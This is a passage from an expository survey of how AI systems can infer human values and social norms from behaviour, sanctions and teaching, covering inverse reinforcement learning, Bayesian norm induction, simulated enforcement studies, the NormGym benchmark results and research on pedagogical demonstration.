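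The agents also adopted the participants' values as their own instead of serving them. The agents received a full point for having money of their own, just as the players had wanted onions in their own pots. This suits an experiment in imitation, but an assistant built the same way would want things for itself, like the robot that wants coffee.

### What a group average says about a culture

The two groups differed in this sample, but the difference was small compared with the differences within each group. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals vary, were 0.21 for White participants and 0.28 for Latino participants, both larger than the group averages. Based on these figures, group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing. A machine that expected a person to be generous because she was Latino would often be wrong.

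Some of that 4 per cent may not be cultural. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning also influenced sharing. Participants received the same pay whatever they did, so they lost only points by being generous. Receiving onions from a computer program for one minute also changed how much people shared, which makes it hard to treat the first-round average as a stable cultural value.

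Averaging over a group can also produce values that no member holds. If half of the group always helps and half never does, a machine trained on all of them will learn a moderate taste for helping. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue that a society's value system is better understood as a set of value systems belonging to different groups. Their method learns a shared meaning for each value and clusters people by how they weigh the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition. Both methods learn from people's stated or observed preferences between options. Applied to the onion game, such a method could look for consistent helpers and non-helpers without first dividing people by ethnicity.

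Even a perfect description of who shares would give only a descriptive norm. The study shows that IRL can detect a modest difference in how two groups behave and express it as numbers that people can inspect. But it doesn't establish that these numbers measure what either group considers right, because nobody asked the participants whether a player with easy access to onions ought to share them.

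### Watching someone who is still learning

The players in the first round had practised the controls but had never played a full round. A player who had not yet worked out when sharing was worthwhile would have looked selfish. Most IRL methods do not account for this because they assume a person's policy stays the same throughout.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from watching someone who is still finding out what is best. In the paper's example, a user of a film service tries many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. The service sees what she watches, but not how much she enjoys it.

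In one version, the only assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the gap between her average enjoyment and what she would have had from always choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. In total, the observer loses hardly more than she loses by experimenting.

But the researchers proved that no method can reliably recover how much a user likes each genre. Two users may both settle on thrillers, although one likes comedies nearly as much and the other can't stand them. If they rarely watch anything else, the observer may never discover this difference.

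In the other version, the user makes noisy choices based on estimates of her own enjoyment, and the estimates become accurate over time. Because she never entirely stops watching any genre, the observer can count how often she picks each one and use the counts to infer how much more she values one than another. If she watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and β is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 points more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks towards zero. Two related guarantees for such users are still conjectures.

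The observer needs to know β here too, and the user's true tastes must stay fixed while she discovers them. The assumption of fixed tastes fits someone choosing films better than it fits a child, whose values may change as adults teach her. The reassurance about early mistakes also depends on watching one person for a long time. In a care home where half the staff are always new, beginners' mistakes remain a constant share of what an observer sees, because new staff keep replacing experienced ones.

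### Can a reward function represent a norm?

IRL infers a reward function, but Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that machines need to represent norms explicitly to coordinate with people and reason morally. A reward function may lead a robot to knock on doors without giving it an explicit rule, "knock before entering", that it could state, discuss or apply to somebody else.

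The following year they tried to show that this also affects behaviour. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), a simulated robot is allowed to care for a patient only while the patient consents. At each step, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of signalling consent and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it, and the latest signal stands until the next one. The robot's description of its situation includes whether it has just given care and whether a signal has just arrived, but not earlier signals.

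They gave a standard IRL algorithm 30 demonstrations of perfect behaviour, each 30 steps long, and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted. Between signals, a patient who had agreed looked the same as one who had refused, so a reward function based only on the current situation could not make the robot treat them differently.

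The problem disappears if the description also includes what the last signal was. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but object that designers would have to know beforehand which parts of the past matter, and that this amounts to already knowing the norm. Recording the entire past would not help a simple algorithm, because the same situation would never occur twice.

They prefer to have the machine search for a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". The consent norm can be written in one line: after consent, give care until the patient withdraws it, and after withdrawal, give none until the patient consents again. The search favours short rules that fit the demonstrations much better than they would fit random behaviour. Once the machine has a candidate rule, it can work out exactly what the robot needs to remember.

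The comparison was one-sided, however, because Kasenberg and colleagues ran IRL on the consent problem but not their own method, which they say would take a long time to find such a complex rule. Their method also needs people to supply the basic facts, such as "consent given", just as IRL needs them to supply its features. They concede that a neural network with a memory could learn both the rewards and what to remember. Such networks are now routine, so the experiment is weak evidence against IRL today.

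The original argument about explicit rules has held up better. Oliveira and colleagues present their learned rewards as easy to inspect, and it is useful to see that another chef's onion is worth 0.27. But one plausible norm in that game is "share when someone asks". None of the 18 numbers recorded whether the other chef had called for help, so neither the agents nor anyone inspecting their rewards could have found that norm.

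Reward functions also allow a large enough benefit to outweigh any norm. If giving care without consent loses a robot 50 points, it will do so for a benefit of 51. Defenders of reward functions can answer that real norms do give way, as when a nurse treats an unconscious patient who cannot consent, and that a machine with only a list of rules still needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has yet to solve this problem. But a robot that has only watched people comply can't tell whether the 50 points represent a strong preference or an absolute prohibition. It would learn more from seeing what happens to someone who breaks the norm.

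## Inferring rules from the sanctions other people receive

A community's norms work like a hidden list of permitted and forbidden acts. Newcomers never see the list, but they see what people do and which acts draw a sanction. The nurse's frown at the temp who walked straight into a resident's room is evidence about the list, and so is the fact that she frowned at no one else that morning. The children in Bandura's film experiment who held back after seeing the attacker punished could easily tell what the punishment was for, but newcomers often can't tell what a sanction is for.

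### Updating beliefs about candidate rules

Suppose the temp had not knocked and was also wearing outdoor shoes. The frown could enforce a rule about either. Bayes' rule works here as it did for the commuter's values. After someone does act *a* and gets reaction *r*, the probability of a candidate norm *N* is:

P(N | a, r) ∝ P(r | a, N) × P(a | N) × P(N)

P(N) is again the norm's starting plausibility, P(a | N) is how likely people are to act this way if the norm is in force, and P(r | a, N) is how likely they are to get that reaction if they do so while the norm is in force.

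The reactions are easier to follow if we ignore P(a | N) for now. Suppose staff sanction 30 per cent of violations and also frown at 1 per cent of permitted acts because they are in a bad mood. The care assistant starts with three equally likely possibilities. After the frown, she sees colleagues knock and enter in outdoor shoes, and nobody objects.

| Possibility | After the frown | After three colleagues pass without a frown | After six |
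|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must knock | 49% | 72% | 86% |
| Staff must not wear outdoor shoes | 49% | 25% | 11% |
| Neither rule exists | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The frown made both rules far more likely than no rule, but it didn't show which of the two applied. The silences pointed to the rule that wasn't about shoes, because six people in outdoor shoes would probably have drawn at least one frown if shoes were the problem.

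### What silence is worth

If people sanction 30 per cent of violations and never sanction permitted acts, each unsanctioned instance of an act multiplies the odds that it is forbidden by 0.7. Ten such instances multiply them by 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, which cuts the odds to about 3 per cent of what they were. The result depends heavily on how readily people object:

| Violations that draw a sanction | Share of the original odds left after ten silences | Silences needed to cut the odds to a twentieth |
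|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 4 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |

A sanction is much stronger evidence than a single silence. With the assistant's figures, one frown multiplies the odds by 30, and it takes about ten silences to undo that.

The calculation also assumes that the ten silences are independent, but they may all have come from the same easy-going supervisor. If there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody present ever objects to anything, ten silences leave 22 per cent of the original odds, and a hundred still leave 20 per cent. Silence is not evidence if nobody else saw the act, and an observer may miss a reprimand given later in private.

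The assistant also has to learn how often people sanction violations. Metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026). A newcomer who sees no sanctions may have joined a permissive workplace or a strict one where people hate confrontation. She can find out more by watching how people react when someone breaks a rule she already knows. If the handbook says that name badges go on the left, she can count how often anyone mentions a badge on the right. The position of a badge makes little difference to anyone, but the reactions show how readily these colleagues enforce rules.

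### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the people who keep it. Its example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. A machine that inferred their goals by inverse reinforcement learning might keep the steps that make an arrow fly and drop the rest. But other villagers mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and their mockery is better evidence of a norm than the arrows are.

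The researchers then simulated groups of 100 agents who knew every rule but not how many members would punish a violation. In each interaction, someone broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the potential victim gained a point if the bystander was a punisher and lost one otherwise, so membership was worthwhile only if more than half the members punished. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gained nor lost points, but everyone still found out whether the bystander was a punisher. Agents could permanently leave the group at any time.

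In one test, 60 per cent of members were punishers. Agents started with the correct estimate but had little confidence in it, as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowered an agent's estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, at which point staying seemed a bad choice. Where nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, agents had many low-stakes chances to correct such a mistake. About three-quarters of these groups lasted for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers was 40 per cent, so that leaving was sensible, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

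These benefits appeared only when silly rules placed little burden on agents. When agents were already confident about the share of punishers, they learned little from the extra rules, and a heavier burden made groups with many silly rules shrink and collapse.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors draw two lessons for machines. The first is that silly rules can vary between places for no reason, while important ones are likely to vary only when something causes them to. The second is that a machine that cannot keep every rule should give up the silly ones first. A machine cannot identify the silly rules from sanctions alone, because people enforce both kinds. A rule that nobody can explain may still be important. Some Latin American groups add ash when they cook maize and give tradition as the reason, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal.

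### Agents that learn to punish

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the maize example and describes a game with a similar problem. Eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and after a delay of 100 steps the poison cut the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents could fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

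In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see, and any agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In another version, a harmless berry was taboo as well. A third version had no taboos.

The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry unless eating it was taboo. With the taboo, they first learned to punish well and then began to avoid the berry. Adding the pointless taboo on a harmless berry made them better at avoiding poison throughout training. It also made their punishment more accurate, whereas some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents. But total reward was reliably higher only in the middle of training, partly because punishing agents for eating the harmless berry wastes points. A later version of the research,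 *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

These agents learned little about the content of the rules by watching others be punished. The game's rules determined which acts left a mark, and an agent learned to avoid a berry largely from direct feedback, when the beam hit that agent. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the newcomer's situation by letting every agent see every sanction in the group. Each agent had a classifier that sorted observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged in these groups without a central authority, and the paper examined when they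 led to better outcomes. The motive to punish what others punish does not in itself favour useful norms over harmful ones.

### Learning from compliance alone

Sanctions are rare where people obey the rules. If one person in a hundred breaks a norm when they have the chance, and others sanction 30 per cent of violations, a newcomer will see a sanction on about three occasions in a thousand. On the other occasions, the newcomer has to rely on P(a | N), the probability that people would act as they do if the norm were in force.

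Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers hidden constraints entirely from demonstrations by experts who always comply. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry described such a method in 2019 for cases where the observer already knows the expert's goal. The observer uses the noisy-choice model to predict how the expert would act without constraints, then looks for likely actions that the expert never takes.

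The nurse never went through the side room to reach the linen cupboard, but how strongly this suggests a rule depends on *m*, the share of her trips that would go through the room if nothing prevented it. If the room is off limits, its share of the probability passes to the other routes, making each of them more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − m). Twenty trips that all avoid the room therefore multiply the odds of a constraint by (1/(1 − m))²⁰. This factor is about a million if the room is a natural shortcut that she would take half the time, but only 1.2 if it is so far out of her way that she would use it on one trip in a hundred. In the second case, her 20 trips are almost no evidence of a constraint.

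Even when the evidence favors a constraint by a factor of a million, the observer can't tell what kind of constraint it is. The door may be locked, or all the nurses may dislike the smell. If a porter walks through the room and gets a reprimand, the observer can settle both questions, because the door was evidently open and somebody objected. A learner that assumes perfect compliance would have to conclude from the porter's trip that the room was never off limits.

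Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, also infer norms from behaviour, without sanctions, but allow for occasional violations. Their agents share a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The candidate norms include prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

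The researchers model this as a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, the agents' joint actions determine how the situation changes and what reward each agent gets. The augmented version adds each agent's beliefs about the norms and a cost for breaking them. An agent's total reward for a step is then:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

R is the agent's own reward, and the sum covers every candidate norm ν. P(ν) is how strongly the agent believes in the norm, C(ν) is the cost of breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history *h* violates it and 0 if not. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of a norm with a cost of 10 would break it only for a gain of more than 8 points. In the experiments, the agents used shortcuts, with some obeying every norm they believed in strongly enough and others drawing a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and following it for ten steps.

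An agent updates its belief in a norm by comparing what the others do with how they would probably act if the norm were in force. If a neighbour walks around apples it would like to eat, the agent becomes more confident in the territory norm. The 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, so the agents updated their belief in each norm as if it were the only one.

One newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of them on average, whereas methods based on trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real, and this fell to 6 per cent when the experienced agents followed just one norm. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because regular cleaning kept it below that level and they never saw anyone move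 in a dirtier river. They also adopted near-duplicates of real norms, because they considered each norm separately and couldn't notice that one already explained the behaviour they took as evidence for another.

Newcomers also failed to learn a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples but often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time, and after 300 steps newcomers were only 40 per cent sure that this duty existed. A protest from an unpaid cleaner would have helped them learn it, because people don't usually protest about a payment nobody owes them.

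Inferred norms can sustain themselves, because agents who learn a norm start to follow it, which gives newcomers evidence of it. To test this, the researchers gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with a newcomer. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only two agents, so a newcomer had one example to learn from. Agents who redrew their norms every ten steps also often abandoned a long task halfway.

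In a further experiment, three agents started with no established norms. Each acted on norms it partly believed in, the others took this as evidence of those norms, and the group came to agree on a shared set, many of them silly. This happened without sanctions, but only because the agents had a built-in aversion to breaking norms. The experiments explain how a group can keep track of its rules, but not why agents without that aversion would obey them.

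### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can learn a norm from both behaviour and sanctions. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has to reach a counter or a seat and then leave, without knowing the norm that applies to everyone. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

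The 50 norms are arbitrary, so that a model cannot recall them from its training. Twelve restrict where agents may go, such as leaving only by the left door. Eleven cover procedure, such as never moving on two turns in a row. Sixteen set the shape of the queue at the counter, and eleven allocate seats, doors or space, for example by giving each of three groups its own seating area.

The model spends 200 steps in the café, and after each one it outputs its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations. The model then uses its final guess in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a violation, while task success requires only reaching the goals.

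| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new layout | Task success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

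GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it knew the norm, so most of its difficulty came from learning the norm rather than following it. Four smaller models achieved joint success of 3.3 per cent or less in the café. Conventional reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice on each norm, reached at most 12.7 per cent, and its agents stood still for more than half their steps. Each language model had one attempt at learning each norm, so the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly due to luck. The figures describe models available in September 2026.

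Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score how close each stated belief was to the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of the scores they checked. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although their beliefs were still incomplete and they kept breaking the norm. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

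In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised this belief only when one of its own moves drew a penalty. Since every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. Even if each violation had only an independent 3 per cent chance of being sanctioned, 173 unpunished moves would have cut the odds that the belief was true to 0.5 per cent of their earlier value.

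Like the newcomers in the orchard, the models also inferred rules that did not exist. Some 43 per cent of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one case it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but added that the areas around the queue and the doorways were off limits.

### Why a model's own violations might teach it more

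Li and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to learn from other agents, but part of the pattern may have other causes. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation, as many as it earns for reaching both goals, so the model has a reason to focus especially on its own mistakes. In the berry game, punishment changed an agent's behavior through training. Here, the language model's weights stay fixed during the 200 steps, so the penalty can affect it only as information in its instructions.

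A model's own violations may also be more informative. It usually acts on what it believes, so a penalty for a move it thought was safe contradicts that belief. A sanction on someone else may fit what the model already believes, in which case even an ideal learner would have little to revise. Most compliant moves fit dozens of possible norms, so each should change an ideal learner's beliefs only slightly on average. To find out how much evidence the models neglect, researchers would have to compare them with a Bayesian learner that sees the same events. NormGym's reference planner cannot serve this purpose because it already knows the norm.

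The model also receives the two kinds of sanction in different forms. The prompts describe the newcomer's own penalties in words and keep a record of up to five earlier ones. Other agents' sanctions appear only as red crosses in the picture of the current step. If the model misses a cross, no text repeats the information, so some of what looks like weak social learning may be a failure to read the picture. Researchers could check this by recording every agent's sanctions in the same words. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, because the prompts list the other agents' positions in text.

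The comparison with people is also less clear than the table suggests. Fifty participants attempted two norms each, an average of four people per norm, and the 88 per cent figure uses only the best score on each norm. If success were all or nothing and everyone were equally able, an individual success rate of 41 per cent would be enough to produce a best-of-four figure of 88 per cent. Li and colleagues chose this measure to show that the tasks are solvable, which it does, but it does not establish that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5. Most participants said they had relied on watching others or on both kinds of evidence equally, but people's reports of how they learned something are not always accurate.

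Norms are harder to learn in real workplaces, in some ways, than in NormGym, where sanctions are public, immediate and certain, and the norm never changes. None of this holds in a care home, where someone may frown about something that happened yesterday. But a model in a care home could use what it already knows about privacy to guess that staff should knock, while nothing it learned in training would help it guess the shape of a café queue.

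### Habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer who copies everything will follow the norm without identifying it. Li and colleagues checked for this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly. They gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six norms and never named the habit as the norm. Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade using a door. For one of them, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

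This is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems, because joint success counts only violations of the true norm. A model that also copied the pauses could still have scored 100 per cent. The stated beliefs are better evidence, but these eight norms were among the easiest for the model.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) measured the copying and found a great deal. In their experiment, a newcomer joins two other language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden writing norm, such as including a dagger symbol or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". Otherwise they reply "No response." The experiment includes 48 such norms. Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions largely failed to follow them, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet.

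Results improved when a second model edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The best editor, Gemma 4 31B, produced messages that followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average. But when individual members of the group also had their own habits, the editors copied those too, and the editors that followed the norm best tended to copy these habits the most. If one member uses an odd word and another gets answers without it, the word can't be compulsory, but the editors largely failed to use this evidence.

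The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. Gemma followed the norm less than half as often, and its accuracy on the questions also fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied pointless actions more selectively when copying meant a material loss.

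The two projects' findings may be compatible. *Reading the Room* used mostly small models, and its established members always complied, so the newcomer never saw anyone else receive a sanction. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

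### Training a model to infer norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach this skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms in four ways. They trained it to pick the norm from a list, to choose a permitted action, to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, or to do the last two together. They then tested it on the other 17 norms, which were variations on the first 33.

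The model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves in the exercises rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But when it had to learn a new norm in the café by itself, training on judgement alone left its joint success at zero. The combined training did best, raising joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent. In the exercises, the model received a history of other agents' moves and sanctions with a specific question about it, whereas in the café it had to decide for itself what to look for. Even after training, its beliefs in the café hardly changed when it saw other agents act or receive sanctions. A larger model might transfer the skill better, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

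## Behaviour meant to teach and behaviour merely observed

The agents in NormGym and in the simulated orchard pursued their own goals while the newcomer watched. A care assistant sees plenty of behaviour like that, but her colleagues also do some things to teach her, such as the slow knock. A colleague who only wants to enter a room knocks in whatever way is convenient, while one who wants the assistant to learn the rule knocks in a way that rules out other explanations, for instance by standing well back and waiting so that she can't mistake the pause for fumbling with a trolley.

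### Choosing acts by what an observer will conclude

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner does it as efficiently as hygiene allows. Someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly in full view, because the beginner needs to learn that raw meat mustn't touch other food.

In their model, an observer who sees trajectory ξ assumes that the person is simply doing the task, and uses the noisy-choice model and Bayes' rule to work out P_observer(R | ξ), the probability of each reward function R. A demonstrator who is showing the task works out what the observer would conclude from each trajectory, and favours those that lead to the truth:

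P_showing(ξ | R) = P_observer(R | ξ)^α / Σ P_observer(R | ξ′)^α

The sum covers every trajectory ξ′ that the demonstrator could have chosen. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to choose the most informative trajectory.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use an example small enough to calculate. A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If they may, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either. If they may not, everyone keeps to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out undecided, sees one person take the pavement, and knows whether that person is teaching:

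| What the person is doing | Chance of walking on the grass, if it is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden, after seeing the person take the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 50% | 67% |
| Teaching, with α = 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Teaching, with α = 3 | 96% | 97% |

The walk along the pavement looks the same in every row, but it is stronger evidence in a lesson because a teacher would probably have stepped on the grass if that were allowed.

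### People showing a task

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like the demonstrator in the model. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others earned one if a partner who saw their route did well. Often two routes were available, and one left the goal unclear for longer. For two of the goals, people who were showing a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The people showing a partner chose the clearer route more often even though anyone watching would have known the goal once they reached it.

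In the second experiment, 58 people played on a grid of white and coloured tiles with a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous tile lost the player 2 points. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. One group just collected points. The other group also earned whatever a later player won on a different grid after watching them play.

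People in the first group took efficient routes. Those who were showing wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles did not reduce their score. A nurse on a busy shift would probably do less showing, because every extra step takes time.

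Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still recovered the true rewards better from the routes of people who were showing the task than from those of people who were only doing it. However, the researchers had not allowed it to give any coloured tile a positive value. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from the stepping back and forth that purple tiles had a positive value.

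### Observers who know they are in a lesson

A follow-up paper, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), refined the model so that demonstrators weigh teaching against their own interests. Each step earns its ordinary reward plus κ times the change in the observer's belief in the truth. If κ is 5, a step that raises this belief from 40 to 80 per cent earns 2 extra points, enough to offset a 2-point loss along the way.

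They also showed new participants the 464 recordings from the tile experiment and asked which colours were safe. They told some of these observers that the person in the recording knew about them and was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the person really was teaching, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told to expect teaching. The second difference was only just statistically significant.

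Real teaching raised observers' confidence by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and expecting a lesson raised it by 3.6. Expecting a lesson therefore increased confidence about as much as real teaching did, but it increased accuracy much less.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

Outside an experiment, the learner may not know whether it is being taught. In the grass example, suppose that walking on the grass is allowed and that the robot wrongly assumes it is watching a perfect teacher. Half the time the person will take the pavement by chance, and the robot will become certain of a rule that does not exist. Now suppose the person is a perfect teacher, but the robot assumes she is only walking somewhere. She will avoid the grass only if it is forbidden, and the robot will then be 67 per cent sure, correctly, that it is. Because this robot is still unsure, it has reason to keep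 watching, whereas the first robot thinks it already knows the rule.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. If U is that payoff, then:

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, expects teaching)

The first term in each bracket describes the person and the second describes the robot. The outer two inequalities hold because a robot that responds as well as possible does best when its assumption about the person is right. The middle one holds because teaching, as they define it, helps a literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. So a literal robot does no worse when people start teaching it, but a robot that expects teaching can do much worse when people don't teach.

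They then tested both robots on the recordings from the tile experiment. As the proof implies, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that expecting teaching did not help than that it did harm.

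Part of the reason is that people taught less consistently than the model assumed. The teaching model fitted better than the model of ordinary behaviour for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while that of the literal robot hardly changed. But the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

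Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model can predict most of what people do and still lead a robot to misjudge what they want, because many acts are easy to interpret under any model. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example with nine observations and two models. In six of the observations, the robot can tell what the person wants using either model. The model that predicts all nine more accurately makes the robot more likely to misinterpret the other three.

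Teaching works well when designers control both the teacher and the learner. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green and a red block side by side and a blue one further off. A teacher who wants blue next to green could move the blue block over, but the learner might think the goal was to put it next to red. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids the confusion. The researchers trained a simulated teacher to prefer demonstrations whose goal it could infer, and trained the learner in a similar way on its own movements. This pair learned faster than a standard one, especially from few demonstrations. Designers can't retrain human teachers, such as the nurses on a ward, in this way, and Milli and Dragan suggest that they might do better to build simpler robots that people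 find easier to teach.

### Natural pedagogy

*Natural pedagogy* (Csibra and Gergely, 2009) proposes that human communication is specifically adapted to pass on general knowledge, and that infants are ready to receive it. On this hypothesis, infants are sensitive to signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact and the sing-song speech adults use with babies. After such a signal, they expect the adult to refer to something and tend to assume that what they learn applies to a whole kind of thing. For example, a child who sees an adult demonstrate how to open a milk carton would learn how to open similar cartons, not just what the adult did to that one.

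If the hypothesis is right, a single demonstration could provide evidence of a norm that a single ordinary act cannot. Seeing one colleague fold a towel gives the care assistant no reason to believe there is a rule about folding. If the colleague catches her eye and folds the towel slowly, a rule becomes more likely, because people seldom demonstrate their personal habits.

Csibra and Gergely cite an experiment in which toddlers watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. The toddlers mostly put the mouse in the house and ignored the hopping. They copied the hopping more often if the adult had first told them that the mouse lived there. Since these toddlers already knew where the mouse was going, they seem to have concluded that the demonstration must be about how it got there.

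The evidence from younger infants is weaker. Csibra and Gergely report that six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze to an object only after eye contact or infant-directed speech. But Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that infants of this age also followed the gaze of an adult who had looked down and shivered, which catches attention without addressing anyone. Eye contact may still make infants more likely to follow a gaze. In *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* (2022), infants followed the gaze of a reliable adult 67 per cent of the time after eye contact and about 60 per cent in the other two conditions.

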